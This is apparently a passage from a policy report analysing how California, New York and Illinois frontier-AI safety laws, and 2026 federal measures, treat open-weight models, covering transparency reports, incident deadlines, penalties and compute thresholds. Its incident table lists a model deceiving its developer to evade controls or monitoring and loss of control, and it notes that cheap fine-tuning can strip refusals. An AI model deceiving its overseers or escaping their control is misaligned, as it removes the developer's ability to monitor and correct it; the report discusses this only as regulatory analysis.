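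Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card with this information is enough. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send state officials a summary of the risks from using their models internally. None of the laws requires the kind of training-data summary that the EU demands.

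The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The table below uses the New York State Assembly's (2026) text of the amended RAISE Act and the engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the same penalties and audit date for the Illinois act as signed.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
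|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | since January 2026 | from 2027 | from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | none | every two years | every year |
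| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces none of these penalties if it doesn't. The sums are small for large developers. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

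Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer met its legal duties, including following its own framework, but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The audit is also yearly, so it may come months after people have downloaded the weights.

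All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this is the rule most likely to improve an open developer's model card. If a company calls its open-weight model safe because the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, but knows that cheap fine-tuning brings that figure close to zero, the claim is arguably misleading even though the 98% is accurate. A court might disagree, and the laws excuse statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

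### Does it matter whether a release is open?

None of the three laws has a separate category for open-weight models. SB 53 mentions the open-source community only as one of the groups that officials should consult about future thresholds. Uploading weights counts as deployment, because all three laws define deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". A developer of an open-weight model must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the weights.

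Some requirements also depend on how a company releases its model. Safety frameworks have to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so an open developer must protect its weights only until release. Under all three laws, giving a model to outsiders does not count as deployment if the main purpose is developing or evaluating it, and Illinois adds "researching" to that list. A company that gave weights to selected researchers, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model, might therefore not need to publish a report in Illinois, even though the weights could leak within days.

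One provision helps counter the ratchet, in which each open release makes the next look less risky by comparison. The laws exclude risks from information that is already public, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore dismiss its model's advice on pathogens if the same information is in textbooks, but not if it is available only from other models such as Kimi or Qwen. SB 1047 was looser because it excluded information available from any source except the largest models and their derivatives.

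### Incidents the developer cannot see

All three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer of open-weight models can detect most of them before release or on a service it runs itself, but much less of the list is useful once other people run the model.

| Reportable incident | Before release, or on the developer's own service | On someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
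| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights, leading to death or injury | Security logs may reveal it | Mostly irrelevant, because the licence lets people copy and modify the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Usage logs may reveal it | The developer learns of it from victims, police or journalists, if anyone identifies the model |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | The developer's staff may notice it | The operator notices first and has no duty under these laws to tell the developer |
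| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | Monitoring may reveal it | Hardly arises, because the developer has no controls or monitoring there |

Under the first row, a developer that imposes fewer limits on users may have fewer incidents to report. The MIT licence allows anyone to modify the weights, so removing a model's refusals is not "unauthorized", even if someone then uses the model to kill. Removing them might be unauthorized under a licence that forbids tampering with safeguards.

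The second row is the most relevant to deliberate misuse, but its definition is narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model falls outside this definition, however much damage it does. The recent $6.34 billion loss at Binance exceeds the damage threshold, but it would be reportable only if investigators showed that a frontier model had caused it in one of these ways.

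The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois make little difference to an open developer, which may not learn of an attack until months later. For example, two identical attacks might take place on 1 March, one with a closed model and one with a downloaded model. The closed developer finds the attack in its logs on 3 March and must report it by 18 March in California or 6 March in New York. The open developer hears from the police on 1 September, so its deadlines are 16 September and 4 September. New York's deadline is 12 days earlier in both cases, but both developers can comply even though the open developer's report arrives about six months after the closed developer's.

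None of the laws sets a minimum standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for critical safety incidents. But a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies them, and the developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. An open-weight developer could use its framework to commit to searching hosting platforms for dangerous derivatives of its model, running an address for incident reports, and asking the companies that host the model to pass on evidence of misuse. Those commitments would then be enforceable. However, a developer can avoid them by writing a vaguer framework.

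The laws also let members of the public report incidents to the state, which may be more useful for open-weight models than requiring developers to report them. But the hosting services and investigators most likely to know which model an attacker used don't have to report what they know, and officials can choose whether to review public reports.

The reports stay confidential, though California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Officials can share individual reports with other authorities sooner, but a hospital that needs to know about a new kind of attack has no right to see them.

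### Most open-weight models are probably too small

The compute threshold excludes most of the open-weight models discussed so far. DeepSeek V3's training took about a thirtieth of the threshold. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the EU example would take just over a third, enough to trigger the EU's safety duties but not any of these laws.

OpenAI easily passes the revenue test, but most of the duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if gpt-oss-120b had used all of its 116.8 billion parameters for every training token, it would have needed about 143 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, an implausible amount for a model of its size. OpenAI could therefore release a similar model today without a transparency report, whatever its worst-case tests found.

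GLM-5.3 is probably exempt too, despite its hacking ability. If it uses about 5.5% of its 753 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek V3 does, it would have needed to train on roughly 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute, but it would take an enormous amount of it to reach the threshold.

Among developers of open models, Meta, Alibaba and Google have far more than $500 million in revenue, so they would count as large if they trained a frontier model. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are much smaller and probably had less than that in 2025. If one of them crossed the compute threshold, it would have to file only the basic transparency report and incident reports, and it would face no penalty for omitting them.

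These duties also mostly don't apply to people who modify frontier models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The most natural reading of that definition excludes someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing the refusals from another company's model, so nobody would have to publish a report on the altered version.

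California's legislators noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is hard when a developer does not disclose how much computing power it used. A lower computing threshold would cover more open-weight models, but also many harmless ones. Adding a test for dangerous capabilities would target the law better, but developers would have to run the test before they knew which rules applied.

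### How far the laws reach Chinese companies

A Chinese company that did cross the thresholds could be covered even without a US office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may therefore apply beyond the state. The RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This requirement may exclude few open-weight models, because anyone in New York can download the weights, and a copy running on a New York bank's own servers is operating in the state.

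Enforcement is a bigger obstacle, because each state's attorney general has to sue to enforce its law, and collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult. Alibaba has more business abroad to protect than a start-up whose weights appear on a hosting platform. The laws place no duties on the platform, and none of the penalties would remove the weights from it.

### Federal policy

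In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. The government was to collect and evaluate evidence of risks and benefits, and act if the risks became serious enough, although this would be too late for models whose weights were already public.

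The Trump administration went further in favour of openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it a priority to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI", VentureBeat reported. In 2026 the government intervened more, but mostly with closed models.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. No order could have disabled the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worldwide after its release.

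President Trump also signed an executive order in June that allows the government to access certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed leading companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, reported that developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, while American open-weight models would be exempt, at least initially. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

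Exempting open models from review before release is backwards, because closed models are the ones developers can still fix afterwards. A commentary in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that the review should include them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries. That is a good argument against heavy restrictions, but a short test of the few open models with advanced hacking abilities would hardly be a heavy restriction.

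Washington has also considered acting against Chinese developers. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can export to them. By mid-October it had not done so over open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. A procurement ban keeps a model out of government offices but does not affect criminals who download it.

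Congress may replace the state laws altogether. The *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) went to House committees on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its two lead sponsors, says it would create a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the other lead sponsor, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders against developers when a catastrophe is imminent. A draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

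A power to block releases would restore some of the control that California gave up after SB 1047. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.
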